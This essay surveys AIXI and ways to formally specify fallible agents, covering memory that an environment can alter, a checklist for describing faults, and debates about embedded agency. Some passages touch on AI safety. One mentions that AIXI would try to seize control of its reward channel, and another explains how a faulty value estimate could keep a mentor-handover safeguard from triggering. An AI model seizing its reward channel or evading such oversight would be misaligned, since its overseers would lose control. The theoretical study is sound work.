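# Specifying fallible reasoning formally: bounded agents as extensions of AIXI

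## What AIXI is and what it assumes about its own reasoning

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that reasons without error. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent should act in a world it does not know if it had unlimited computation. The model combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with the standard theory of sequential decisions. The agent remembers everything that has happened to it, weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

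Nobody can build AIXI, but it gives researchers a fixed standard for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the framework the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but says a significant gap remains between it and AI practice. Real reasoners forget, mix up who told them what, get sums wrong and run out of time. Describing such a reasoner as a modified AIXI requires knowing which part of the definition to change, so the full definition is necessary.

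### The loop of actions and percepts

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot, whose history is all the data it has ever received or sent out.

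In AIXI's theory, an environment may react to something the agent did ten thousand steps ago, so the agent cannot safely discard any of its history. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, instead assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next decision.

Two functions describe the two sides of the loop. A policy gives a probability for each action, given the history. An environment gives a probability for each percept, given the history and the current action. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$, is the reward the agent can expect from then on:

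$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big)$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight on reward at step $k$, usually smaller for later steps, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range. An agent with a finite lifetime $m$ gives equal weight to every step up to $m$ and none to later ones.

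If the agent knew its environment, it could go through every possible way of behaving and choose the best. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) says that everything is trivial in his first model because the environment is completely known. The problem becomes difficult when the agent has to work out which environment it is in.

### Solomonoff's prior and the universal mixture

Solomonoff's idea was to let the length of programs decide how plausible a hypothesis is before any evidence arrives. Take a universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

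$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-|p|}$$

Coin flips produce a program $p$ of $|p|$ bits with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. A ten-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a twenty-bit one. Simple explanations therefore dominate, in keeping with Ockham's razor, but every program consistent with the data keeps some weight. In Solomonoff induction, the probability that $y$ comes next after $x$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$.

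If some program $p$ of $|p|$ bits generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most about $1.4\,|p|$ wrong predictions in total, however long the sequence runs. For a law of nature that takes a thousand bits to write down, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes. But Leike notes that the predictor's confidence in the right answer approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

An agent needs a version of this that responds to actions. The universal mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of all environments $\nu$ in a very large class, which includes every computable one:

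$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. The weight $w_\nu$ is larger for environments with shorter programs. It also depends on the choice of $U$, which matters when comparing agents with different priors. Bayes' rule updates the weights as percepts arrive. An environment's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability the environment assigned to the percepts, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to them.

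This learning depends on realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Leike regards the condition as weak when the hypotheses include every computable environment, and points out that current physical theory is computable. An agent with fewer hypotheses can update perfectly and still never find the true environment if it is not among them.

### The decision rule

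Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest form of AIXI in one line. At step $k$, with a lifetime of $m$ steps, the agent takes the action

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs $q$, each a possible environment of length $\ell(q)$ bits. It includes only programs that, given all the actions from 1 to $m$, output exactly the listed percepts. The early percepts in that list are the ones AIXI has already received, so a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing. AIXI learns by excluding more of these programs as its history grows. Every program here is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, because each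 is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

The bracket to its left is the total reward in one possible future, which is multiplied by the weight of the programs that lead to that future.

Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts the environment might send, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. These operators must alternate in order of time because the agent will see percept $k$ before it chooses action $k+1$, so it can plan a different reply to each percept. Chess programs use a similar scheme, but they consider the opponent's best move where AIXI averages over percepts. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. Bayes' rule would also require dividing by the probability of the past, but the formula omits this step because that probability is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

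A shorter statement of the same rule is often handier. The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, by their current weights:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\,|\,h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

AIXI follows a policy that makes this as large as possible.

"As large as possible" means as judged by the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that calculates perfectly can still do poorly. AIXI learns the value of what it does but not necessarily of what it never tries, and an alternative that looks bad on the early evidence may never be tried. Leike reports Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments AIXI's rewards never approach the best available. Reasoning is therefore faulty only when it departs from the calculation, and a bad outcome alone does not show that it has.

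### Why no program computes it

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. Then one could write an environment that runs this program as a subroutine and gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the program outputs, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so the universal mixture contains it with some positive weight $w$.

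In the hostile environment, AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it receives no reward. Because it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, its estimate of its future reward approaches 0 and eventually falls below $w$. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so it has lost no weight, and it gives full reward for a deviation. An agent that calculates exactly must therefore value deviating at $w$ or more, so its estimate cannot fall below $w$. This contradiction shows that the program cannot exist.

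Some incomputable functions can still be usefully approximated. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising a guess that eventually comes as close as one likes to the right value, even though the program never outputs how close the guess is. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal that isn't even limit computable could not guide practical research, and they find two obstacles to AIXI being limit computable.

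Ties between actions are one problem. To choose between two actions, the agent must know whether their values differ, but if the values are equal, it can never establish this by approximating them more closely. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem.

The other lies in Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited horizon, which counts reward only in futures that never end. Programs in the mixture can stop producing percepts, which can be pictured as the world ending. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the world goes on forever with no further reward. The original definition assigns a higher value to the second action. The value formula given earlier avoids this mistake because it counts every reward received. With that formula and the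 margin $\varepsilon$, AIXI becomes limit computable.

Hutter called AIXI limit-computable in 2012. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) qualify this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, saying that exact AIXI may be one level higher on the scale of incomputability. Versions of AIXI with limits on time and program length can run in principle, but they are different agents.

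### Five assumptions in the formula

AIXI's definition includes five assumptions about the agent that performs the calculation, each corresponding to a part of the formula. These assumptions are separate from the question of whether anything could compute it.

The condition under the last sum assumes that the history is complete and true. It keeps only the programs that reproduce $o_1r_1\ldots o_{k-1}r_{k-1}$, and the formula takes that string to be what the environment actually sent. In Hutter's words, AIXI "stores the entire interaction history and has perfect memory". The formula uses one symbol for both an event and the record of it, so it cannot express a difference between them. If a single symbol of the record were false, the agent would eliminate every program that predicted the true symbol and keep only programs that output the false symbol, as if the environment had sent it.

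The same sum also assumes exact updating. The agent must know which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history, including programs that run forever without printing another symbol, and it must add up their weights without omitting or double-counting any. This assumption could fail even if the first held, because an agent could record evidence perfectly and still give it the wrong weight.

Exact expected values depend on the alternating sums, which cover every future up to the end of the agent's life. With only two actions and two possible percepts per step, twenty steps give $4^{20}$ futures, more than a trillion, and the agent must weigh each one under every surviving program. The formula does not allow for sampling, rounding or stopping the search early.

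AIXI also assumes that it maximises exactly. If one action is better by a billionth, $\arg\max$ returns that action every time. A less obvious assumption lies in the inner $\max$ operators, which represent the agent's own later choices. When AIXI chooses an action, it assumes that at the next step it will have the full history and the correct weights, and will again choose the best action. This is true for AIXI. Leike notes that arriving at a history never changes what the agent had planned to do there. Someone who expects to have forgotten the plan by tomorrow should plan differently today, but the formula cannot represent that expectation.

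The last assumption is that the environment receives the action the agent chose. The $a_k$ on the left of the formula is the same $a_k$ that goes into $U$ on the right, so nothing can change the action in between. This assumption is part of a broader picture called dualism, in which the agent's workings lie outside the environment and the environment cannot alter them. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter describes agent and environment as two machines that share an input and an output tape but cannot reach each other's working memory. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and mention the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. The picture is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the world it acts in, and that world can heat it,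 damage it or switch it off.

Dropping dualism also undermines realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption seemed undemanding for an agent outside the world, but it fails for an agent that shares a world with others like itself. AIXI considers computable environments (and some that a program can only approximate from below) but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about agents that must reason about others like themselves.

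Wyeth and Hutter examined the most obvious repair, which is to let a single universal distribution predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They tested the resulting "joint AIXI" in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability this agent assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture always keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. These sequences are incomputable and constructed to cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. The agent might well behave sensibly, but it no longer has the proof that its beliefs are sound whatever it does. AIXI has that proof because it is modeled as separate from its environment.

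### Two doors

A small example illustrates all five assumptions. A prize is behind either the left door or the right door, with equal probability. Two sources report its location, and their errors are independent. Source A is correct 90% of the time and reports left. Source B is correct 60% of the time and reports right. The agent can open one door, for a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise, or take a safe option with a reward of 0.8.

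This toy example replaces the universal mixture over infinitely many programs with two hypotheses, each with a weight of one half. The agent makes only one decision, so the inner $\max$ operators disappear and there is no planning.

The history consists of the two reports, each labeled with its source. If the prize is on the left, the chance of getting exactly these reports is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, since A must be right and B wrong. If it is on the right, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 for left, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857. Taking the reports one at a time gives the same odds, since A's report alone gives 9 to 1 and B's contrary report multiplies that by 0.4/0.6.

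| Action | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0.857 × 1 | 0.857 |
| Open the right door | 0.143 × 1 | 0.143 |
| Take the safe option | certain | 0.8 |

The exact agent chooses the left door and opens it. One time in seven it finds nothing there, even though it reasoned correctly. The left door's expected advantage over the safe option is only 0.057, and the two options are equally good when the probability of left is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If a fault lowers the odds from 6 to 1 to 5 to 1, the agent has a wrong belief but still takes the right action. If the odds fall to 3 to 1, it takes the safe option, which is the worse choice.

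## What a specification of a fallible agent must state, and whether to start from AIXI

The exact agent in the two-door example opens the left door. Suppose another agent receives the same two reports and takes the safe option. It has chosen badly, but this one choice does not show how it reasons or what it would do with different evidence.

A specification of a fallible agent must state five things. The table gives them for one possible fault, giving evidence too little weight. The two reports should give odds of 6 to 1 for the left door, but an agent with this fault gets the square root of that, about 2.45 to 1.

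| What to state | Two-door example |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, with its prior and utility fixed | An exact agent that starts with one half on each door and values the prize at 1 and the safe option at 0.8 |
| The step at which the fault enters | Belief: the agent remembers both reports correctly but updates on them wrongly |
| The rule or distribution that generates the fault | The agent always takes the square root of the odds the evidence supports |
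| What the agent believes about the fault | Nothing: it takes its own odds to be correct |
| What would count as the specification being wrong | The agent opens a door on evidence weaker than 16 to 1 |

At odds of 2.45 to 1, the agent gives the left door a probability of 0.71, so it prefers the safe option at 0.8.

The benchmark needs a fixed prior because an exact agent with a different prior could behave the same way. An exact agent that started with a probability of 0.29 for the left door would also reach 0.71 after the two reports, and it would take the safe option without making a mistake.

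Naming the step matters because several faults lead to the safe option here. An agent that has forgotten A's report gives the right door a probability of 0.6. Another agent might remember everything but miscalculate the value of the left door as 0.757 instead of 0.857. Both take the safe option, but without it the first would open the right door and the second would open the left.

The rule has to cover cases that have not come up yet. "Underweights evidence" describes a result, while the square root gives a definite belief for any set of reports. A rule can also be random, for example if the agent loses each report with a probability of 0.1. For faults in planning, *Human irrationality* (2021) proposes a systematic method, which is to write down the equation for correct planning and change one part of it. The equation is the Bellman update:

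$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

For each action $a$ in state $s$, the agent adds the immediate reward $r$ to the value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, and averages over the possible next states $s'$ using their probabilities $P$. It then takes the action with the highest average. An optimist has a distorted $P$, a short-sighted agent has too small a $\gamma$, and an erratic agent chooses by some rule other than $\max$. In AIXI, the full history takes the place of the state.

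An agent's beliefs about a fault can change its behaviour even when the fault stays the same. If the underweighting agent knew about its habit, it could square 2.45 and recover the correct odds of 6 to 1. An exact agent that wrongly suspected itself of the same habit would square 6 and become overconfident at 36 to 1.

The figure of 16 to 1 in the table follows from the rule. The agent opens a door only when its own odds exceed 4 to 1, so the evidence must support odds of more than 16 to 1. Source A's report alone supports 9 to 1. An exact agent would act on that report. If the agent that is supposed to underweight evidence also acts on it, the specification is wrong. Without such a prediction, one could explain any behaviour by revising the rule after every choice.

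### Faults, ignorance and resource bounds

An agent that has only the two reports does not know where the prize is, and AIXI would not know either. Better reasoning from the same evidence would not remove this ignorance.

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives forgetting to buy soap at the shop as an everyday example of a fault. The shopper could have bought soap, and doing so was the better choice according to their own beliefs and desires.

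Schwarz also imagines offering the reader £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts the reader is already sure of, so an ideal reasoner would give it at once. The ten seconds are a resource bound, and the reader's failure to answer in time results from applying that bound to a hard problem. The same bound would not prevent an answer if the number were 15. A specification should therefore state the limit separately from any error that results from it.

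The missing answer counts as a fault if the benchmark is AIXI, which has unlimited computation, but perhaps not if the benchmark is the best program that a human brain could run in ten seconds. Every real reasoner has limited computation. Schwarz calculates that a robot with beliefs about only 50 independent propositions would need to store about 1.1 quadrillion probabilities, unless it made simplifying assumptions. But he points out that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which act an agent chooses, and doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. For example, brushing one's teeth out of habit takes almost no thought and may still be the best thing to do.

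### How the purpose changes the checklist

The benchmark is the difficult part of describing people, because their goals are usually unknown and have to be inferred from the same behaviour that contains the faults.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studies this problem with simulated people who have biases such as short-sightedness or optimism. It uses a Boltzmann model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option with value $V$ is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ rises the person picks the best option more reliably. The paper compares three ways of inferring what the person wants: assuming $\beta$ is 1, fitting $\beta$ to the person first, and using an exact model of the bias. The first two replace the actual fault rule with a general level of noise.

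The choice of rule strongly affects what an observer can learn about an agent's goals. *Human irrationality* argues that an observer who assumes people are rational can end up with worse beliefs about their goals than one who ignores their behaviour and keeps the prior. It also argues that errors carry extra information if the observer models them correctly. In the example of the two doors, an exact agent choosing between the left door and the safe option always takes the door, which shows only that the door is better. A Boltzmann agent with $\beta=10$ takes it about 64% of the time, and an observer who knows $\beta$ can infer the difference of 0.057 from that frequency.

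A designer, by contrast, can set the benchmark and inspect the program. Part of the fault rule, such as how many steps ahead to search, is therefore an engineering decision. Schwarz describes AI systems that approximate their probabilities and expected utilities, often with a separate process that chooses how precise to be when a lot is at stake. That process needs some estimate of the system's own errors, so the designer also has to decide what the agent believes about its faults. The specification is wrong if the finished system makes errors that the rule does not allow.

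A safety proof usually has to cover every fault in a stated class, so an error rate fitted to past behaviour is not enough. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) shows how such a proof depends on the benchmark. It describes an AIXI-style agent that hands control to a mentor when its estimate of the best achievable value falls to −1 or below. The agent can never rule out that some unseen event would bring the worst possible reward, $-L$, from then on. If $L$ is large enough, this possibility lowers the estimate and triggers the handover. The agent gives the mentor only a constant number of time steps for safety, however long it runs. But the paper's first theorem depends on the prior weight of the true environment, so the guarantee is specific to the prior.

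That paper deals with the danger of ignorance, where an agent in a novel situation may be acting on the wrong model of the world. A fault in the agent would be a separate danger. The trigger for calling the mentor uses the agent's own estimate of its prospects, so if a fault made that estimate too high, the agent might not call the mentor when it should. To cover this case, the proof would need a limit on the overestimate.

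### The case for starting from AIXI

The checklist requires a benchmark, but it does not have to be AIXI. Cole Wyeth argues for AIXI in *AIXI Agent foundations*, a sequence of posts. Critics often say informally that AIXI cannot describe an agent that has limited resources or is part of its world. Wyeth wants researchers to state these limitations rigorously within the theory, and he expects that many can be repaired or will not arise in practice. For example, researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, and his work with Hutter, discussed in the previous section, proved one specific way in which it can. Wyeth is less confident about limited computation, where he thinks Solomonoff induction is probably unrealistic.

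Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defends idealised agents more generally. Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning that it is unrealistic but nobody can understand the complicated cases without it. His essay *unbounded analysis* supports this with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, but Shannon had understood what a chess program needed to do, which Poe had not. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about what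 the problem is.

He adds that an exact definition makes it harder to evade criticism. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that the definition meant something else.

This method can also be used for agents with faults. An analyst can assume unlimited computation while describing an agent that has very little, or one that has plenty but forgets things. Yudkowsky identifies two pitfalls that are especially relevant here. One is simplifying away the confusing part of the problem, which is easy when the subject is error and the starting point is an agent that makes no errors. The other is putting the confusing part into a "residual term" that nobody knows how to calculate. His example is an agent that calculates the effects of its actions on the world, plus a term for whatever those actions might do to its own hardware. "AIXI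 plus an error term" would be equally empty without a rule for generating the errors. Yudkowsky also says that even with unlimited computing power, nobody has a solution for an agent whose environment can affect its workings. He therefore supports starting from AIXI without claiming that it covers every fault.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is working towards a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, also starts from AIXI, but treats its weaknesses as problems to solve. These include limited computation, true environments missing from the agent's hypotheses, and the lack of any theory of real agents that fall short of the ideal. Kosoy is more willing than Wyeth to replace central parts of the model, but she keeps expected utility and rejects the objection that human irrationality refutes it. She argues that people who learn about their irrational behaviour tend to recognise it as such and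 act differently, unless the matter is too minor to bother with. If she is right, it makes sense to describe people as departing from a benchmark that they would themselves accept.

### The case for different foundations

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside its world needs a different theory from AIXI. They object that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much larger than its world, not that it is idealised or impossible to run. A real agent is smaller than its world and made of the same kind of parts, so it has no clean boundary for inputs and outputs. It can also reason about itself and change itself. A good approximation to AIXI would approximately solve AIXI's problem, but they hold that an embedded agent also faces problems that are "different in kind".

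In one of their examples, an agent that knows its own source code must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

Given enough time, the agent takes the $5 because it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Proving this would lead the agent to take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to prove the statement itself.

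This case is hard to fit into the checklist. The agent has forgotten nothing and every line of its proof is valid, so no step is obviously at fault. AIXI avoids the problem because its formula treats actions as free inputs and does not predict them. Demski and Garrabrant's argument is therefore strong for agents that reason about their own choices, but weaker for simpler faults. An agent that forgets a report or gets a sum wrong can still be separate from its environment, as AIXI is, and we can say exactly what it forgot or miscalculated.

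They also raise a difficulty about learning when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule still guarantees predictions nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis, with an extra loss that depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often things happen. An observer could easily mistake this for faulty updating, even though the agent is following Bayes' rule exactly. The benchmark should therefore list the hypotheses as well as their weights.

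### AIXI Labs and the convergence claim

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation whose members include Wyeth, announced its launch in July 2026. It believes that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If so, AIXI would be more than a convenient benchmark, and such agents' faults, measured against AIXI, should shrink as the agents improve. The organisation plans to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test them on agents built from large language models.

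AIXI Labs admits that its claim needs more rigour, and that it is unsure what path the convergence would take or how close it would come. It lists four unsettled questions:

- how best to model agents inside the world that reason about themselves as they improve
- how limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses
- how an ideal predictor should turn the universal distribution into a proper probability measure, given that its probabilities can add up to less than one
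- whether any other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction

Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no real system ever converges to AIXI.

One commenter on the announcement found it plausible that a theorist could define a series of agents that converge to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that systems trained by today's popular methods converge to it. AIXI's task is to maximise reward given a history, whereas developers use reward as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want. The commenter argued that the need for such a signal explains why developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Any replacement would have to communicate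 the developers' wishes at least as well. On this view, advanced AI solves something closer to an assistance game, in which the agent must work out what a person wants.

Some theory supports convergence. *From AGI to ASI* describes pretraining on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and cites work showing that a good enough predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, but it calls such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* acknowledges another gap, which is that reinforcement learning produces a policy without any explicit planning that an observer can inspect. AIXI's beliefs and its value calculation are separate parts of a formula, so one can say which of them contains a fault, but a trained network may not separate them.

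A commenter on that post objected that AIXI does not account for inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system adopts the goal its training was meant to give it. AIXI has its goal by definition. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn how its rewards come about. A bad prior could leave it with a lasting false belief about this, and it might then behave much as if it were pursuing a wrong goal.

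Another commenter suggested using AIXI as a baseline to find out when and how closely trained agents resemble it. This doesn't require trained agents to converge to AIXI, but the result depends on the goal that the benchmark assigns to the agent. For example, a system that gives up some reward to do what a person evidently wants has made a mistake by AIXI's standard, but may have chosen correctly in an assistance game.

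## Specifying a memory that can be altered or lost

A description of an agent that forgets, or that someone has deceived, must include two strings of symbols, the true history and the agent's record of it, whereas AIXI's formula has only one. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) add the record by letting the environment write the agent's memory. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gives the example of a robot that gets amnesia after a collision, as a person might. He and Ring assume that the agent's code stays intact, because altered code is a separate fault.

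### A memory that the environment writes

At step $t$ the agent reads its memory state $m_t$ and acts on it. The environment replies with the whole of the next memory state:

$$a_t=\pi(m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=o_t$$

The environment sends the entire record at every step rather than one new percept, so the environment can extend, shorten or rewrite the record. The agent starts with an empty memory. It calculates values exactly as AIXI does, but with its memory $m_t$ in place of the true history, and it does not account for the possibility that the two differ.

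Orseau and Ring call a remembered history true if it grows by exactly one action and one observation per step and nothing already in it ever changes. Any other history is counterfeit. This definition compares the memory only with its own earlier versions, so if a camera reports the wrong colour, the history still counts as true as long as the entry stays the same. Read literally, the definition also allows the environment to record an action the agent never took, provided it does so at once and never changes the entry. Their first theorem requires ruling this out, so a complete specification should add that each recorded action is the one the agent took.

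Here the fault is in the agent's memory, which the environment alters or erases according to a rule. The rule has to be specific, such as "the environment deletes the ten oldest entries every night", because some false memory could explain any action.

### How an agent can catch a false record

A deterministic agent can check its memory by working out what it would have done at each point, given the recorded observations. If it finds an action it would not have taken, the history is counterfeit. This is Orseau and Ring's first theorem, and the argument above is the full proof.

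In the two-door example, source A reported left, source B reported right, and the exact agent opened the left door. Suppose the agent later reads one of these records instead:

| Record | What the agent would have done | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: left. B: right. Opened the right door | Open the left door | Yes |
| B: right. Opened the left door | Take the safe option | Yes |
| A: left. Opened the left door | Open the left door | No |
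| A: left. B: left. Opened the left door | Open the left door | No |
| A: right. B: left. Opened the right door | Open the right door | No |

The check catches false evidence only if that evidence would have led to a different decision, and it doesn't tell the agent what actually happened. AIXI would not use the result, because the universal mixture takes past actions as given, so it would go on calculating from a provably false history. For an agent that chooses at random, the check mostly fails, since the agent might have taken almost any recorded action. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its past.

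Their second theorem shows that the number of undetected changes to an agent's memory can grow in proportion to time, even when the agent has a long history and complex behaviour. The environment lets the history grow normally for, say, ten steps, then cuts off the last five entries and changes the observation in the last remaining entry. No recorded action comes after that observation, so nothing on record conflicts with the change. The agent continues from there, and the environment repeats the procedure. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory about 100 times, and the agent remembers about 500 steps, all consistent with its policy.

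This also gives the environment the agent's responses to two different observations after the same past, while the agent remembers only one of those observations.

### Three agents with a reliable clock

A trustworthy clock would defeat this trick, because the agent would notice that its memory is too short. Orseau and Ring therefore ask what happens when the environment must keep the memory at the correct length. They compare three agents that value different things. They call their results "statements" and support them with informal arguments, not proofs.

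| Agent | What it values | Undetected changes despite the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (such as AIXI) | The reward in the latest percept | Unlimited in some environments |
| Prediction-seeking | Receiving the observation it thought most likely | Unlimited in some environments |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments as fast as it can | Finitely many in every environment |

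To fool any of these agents for long, the environment must write a false past containing the actions the agent would have taken, so it has to predict the agent. No program can do this for an incomputable agent in general, but in a simple world the agent's behaviour may become simple enough to predict.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Orseau and Ring use two such worlds, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. The agent makes only finitely many wrong predictions in either, and they argue that its behaviour becomes computable after some step $T$. A forger's program can therefore store the agent's first $T$ actions in each world and compute the rest. From then on, it alternates at each step between giving the agent a past of all zeros and a past of all ones, each exactly the past the agent would have had in the corresponding world. The argument does not prove that perfect prediction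 makes the agent's actions computable, which is probably why they present the result only as a statement.

The argument for the reward-seeking agent relies on Orseau's earlier result that AIXI stops exploring in some environments and settles into a computable routine. Making the agent explore more may not help, because it must still collect reward most of the time, and the forger can alter its memory during those steps if it can predict when they occur. The agent could try to encrypt its memory, but only in a world where its actions affect that memory, which is not the case in a world that always shows 0.

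The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because it can't be predictable. If it were, some other environment would match the true one in every respect except its response to an action the agent never takes. The agent could never tell the two apart, which contradicts Orseau's proof that it eventually learns how its environment behaves.

Orseau and Ring admit that a forger might not need to predict the agent if it could turn the real history into a consistent false one by some simple transformation, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. They rule out this swap because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out other transformations. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that this version of the agent works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Even a finite number of changes can do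 great harm, since a single change can replace the entire memory.

### Why choosing at random can help

AIXI never needs to choose at random. Orseau and Ring's third theorem proves that an agent with an alterable memory sometimes does.

In the proof, the environment gives the agent the same memory state after each of the first two steps and records which action the agent takes at step 2. From step 3 onwards, repeating that action earns nothing and resets the memory to the same state, while any other action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always has the same memory state, so it keeps repeating the action and never earns anything. An agent that could remember its failures could switch actions and collect the full reward from then on.

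An agent that picks uniformly among $|A|$ actions avoids the noted one with probability $1-1/|A|$, so this is its long-run average reward. The published proof gives $1/|A|$, which is correct only for two actions. With four actions, the average is 3/4, not 1/4. The theorem still holds with the correct value, and the gap between the two agents approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of actions grows.

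Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a more natural example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. If he takes the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second exit takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

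If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. No deterministic plan takes him home. But he can continue with probability $p$ each time, which gives him an expected payoff of

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

His expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. With a perfect memory he would get 4, so forgetting lowers his expected payoff by 8/3 even if he plans as well as possible. If he also refuses to choose at random, he loses another 1/3. The first loss comes from his limited memory, and the second comes from using a poor policy given that limit.

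Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent gains from randomizing only under what they call absentmindedness, where two points on the same path look identical to the agent. Without absentmindedness, each path contains a given choice at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in the probability and is highest at 0 or 1. The driver may make the same choice twice on one trip, which is why $p^2$ appears in his payoff. An agent that has only forgotten A's report, as in the two-door example, has no reason to toss a coin. Tossing one coin in the bar and following the result at both intersections wouldn't help the driver either, since that only averages payoffs of 0 and 1.

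### Planning in the bar and deciding on the road

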